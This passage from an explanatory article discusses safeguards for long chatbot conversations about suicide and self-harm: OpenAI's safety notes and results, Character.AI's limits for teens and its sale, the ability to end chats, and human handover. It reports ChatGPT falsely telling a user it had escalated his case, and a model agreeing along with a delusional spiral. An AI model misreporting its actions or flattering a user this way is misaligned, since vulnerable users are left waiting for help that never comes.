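| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

So before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm in this test. We can't tell how often it still fails, because a 50% improvement could mean that the rate of intended responses rose from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. At 30%, it would still fail in most of these conversations.

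These results also don't isolate the effect of the notes. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's training and policies at the same time, and the notes are mainly for risks that span several conversations, so they may have contributed little to the gains in single long conversations.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a note that records a line of fiction as a confession could make ChatGPT more cautious with the user in later chats. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, so the notes don't seem to make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how long ChatGPT keeps a note or whether users can read and correct it.

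### Breaks, limits and closed chats

A break may change the person's state of mind, but it doesn't change the model's input. When someone returns to the same chat after a night's sleep, the model still receives the same earlier conversation. In a companion app with stored memory, parts of that conversation can carry over even into a new chat.

Starting a new conversation removes the old replies from the model's input, and deletion was the most reliable repair in Shnaidman's experiments. But the person comes back with the same beliefs and habits.

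Restarting the conversation is especially risky right after a disclosure. Someone who has just told a chatbot for the first time that they want to die would have to say it again, and they might not. If an app has to start over at that point, it should at least carry over a short note of what the person said.

Character.AI has gone furthest in limiting young people's conversations. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime, it set a limit of two hours a day, which it said it would lower over time (Fortune, 2025). A user with a two-hour limit would never reach California's three-hour reminder. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers can still use the platform to make videos, stories and streams with characters.

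A ban on long role-play for minors requires detecting users' age but not their distress, and it covers every minor identified. However, it also takes away conversations that comforted some of them, and it may send others to less careful services. Character.AI gave its users just under four weeks to adjust, which was probably kinder than cutting off a favourite character overnight.

In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter teen mode for ChatGPT and planned to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In September, California's governor signed several bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

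A model can also end a conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that matters. Claude should use it only when the user asks it to end the chat, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive or persistently harmful user. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

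This design depends on the history more than any other here, because the model deciding whether to end the conversation has read it and helped write it. The model would be unlikely to stop a delusional spiral, in which the user is friendly and the model agrees with them. After the model ends a chat, the user can also immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows editing so that people don't lose important long conversations, but the new branch can contain most of the turns that caused the trouble.

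### Handing over to a person

A human reviewer may read the same transcript as the model, but hasn't spent 80 turns writing one side of it. For example, if a teenager has agreed to link their account to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parents when both its software and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. Parents can't read the conversations by default, and OpenAI says it shares only what they or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

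The evidence on how reliably alerts reach parents is very weak. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* mentions a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to establish a failure rate, but the result is a reason to publish one.

A service could ask adult users, while they are well, to name a trusted contact, and agree with them on what would trigger a message to that person. The threshold would need to be high, because flags can often be wrong. The choice of contact also matters, because the user's fears may involve a partner or parent.

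The handover also has to actually happen. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had escalated his case to OpenAI, but it had no way to do so. Software outside the chat model should therefore send the alert and confirm it to the user, so that users don't wait for help that isn't coming.

These safeguards all require a company to read or keep very private conversations, and those records can outlast the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million, as the platform's buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the court approves the sale, adults' chat histories will move to the new owner so that those users can keep using them, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred.

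A draft Character.ai sale contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions on handling user data that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The company stresses that it isn't selling data to a data buyer. But people who expect strangers to own their conversations one day may be less willing to tell a chatbot that they are in danger, and a safeguard can't respond to what they leave out.

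### Stepping out of the story without turning cold

An abrupt change of tone can itself do harm. The best evidence that a model may withdraw as signs of suicide risk accumulate comes from the OLMo-2-32b experiment in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. Forty-three therapists and trainees wrote messages for five fictional clients, with each message revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They rated 829 of the model's replies, partly on whether each one invited the client to say more.

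Each message added a risk factor, so the conversation became both longer and more worrying, and we can't tell from the study which made the model withdraw. The study also tested only one model. Still, the researchers cite clinical evidence that asking people about suicide doesn't give them suicidal thoughts and may reduce such thoughts. If a model goes quiet, or recites a hotline number and changes the subject, the user may miss that benefit.

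When the model pauses Elena's story to ask who is speaking, it can keep its warm tone while a banner appears outside the story. If the answer is "just Elena", the scene can continue. If the user is in trouble, the model should stop speaking as the lover but stay attentive to the user.

The software could reduce the influence of the lover's old replies by giving the model only the user's messages and a short factual note. Liu and colleagues found that chatbots intervened in time far more often when they received the user's messages gathered in a new chat, although that setup also differed in several other ways. Nobody in that experiment had shared a long story with the chatbot. A real user might answer the question by bringing up something the lover had promised, and the model would need a way to look it up.
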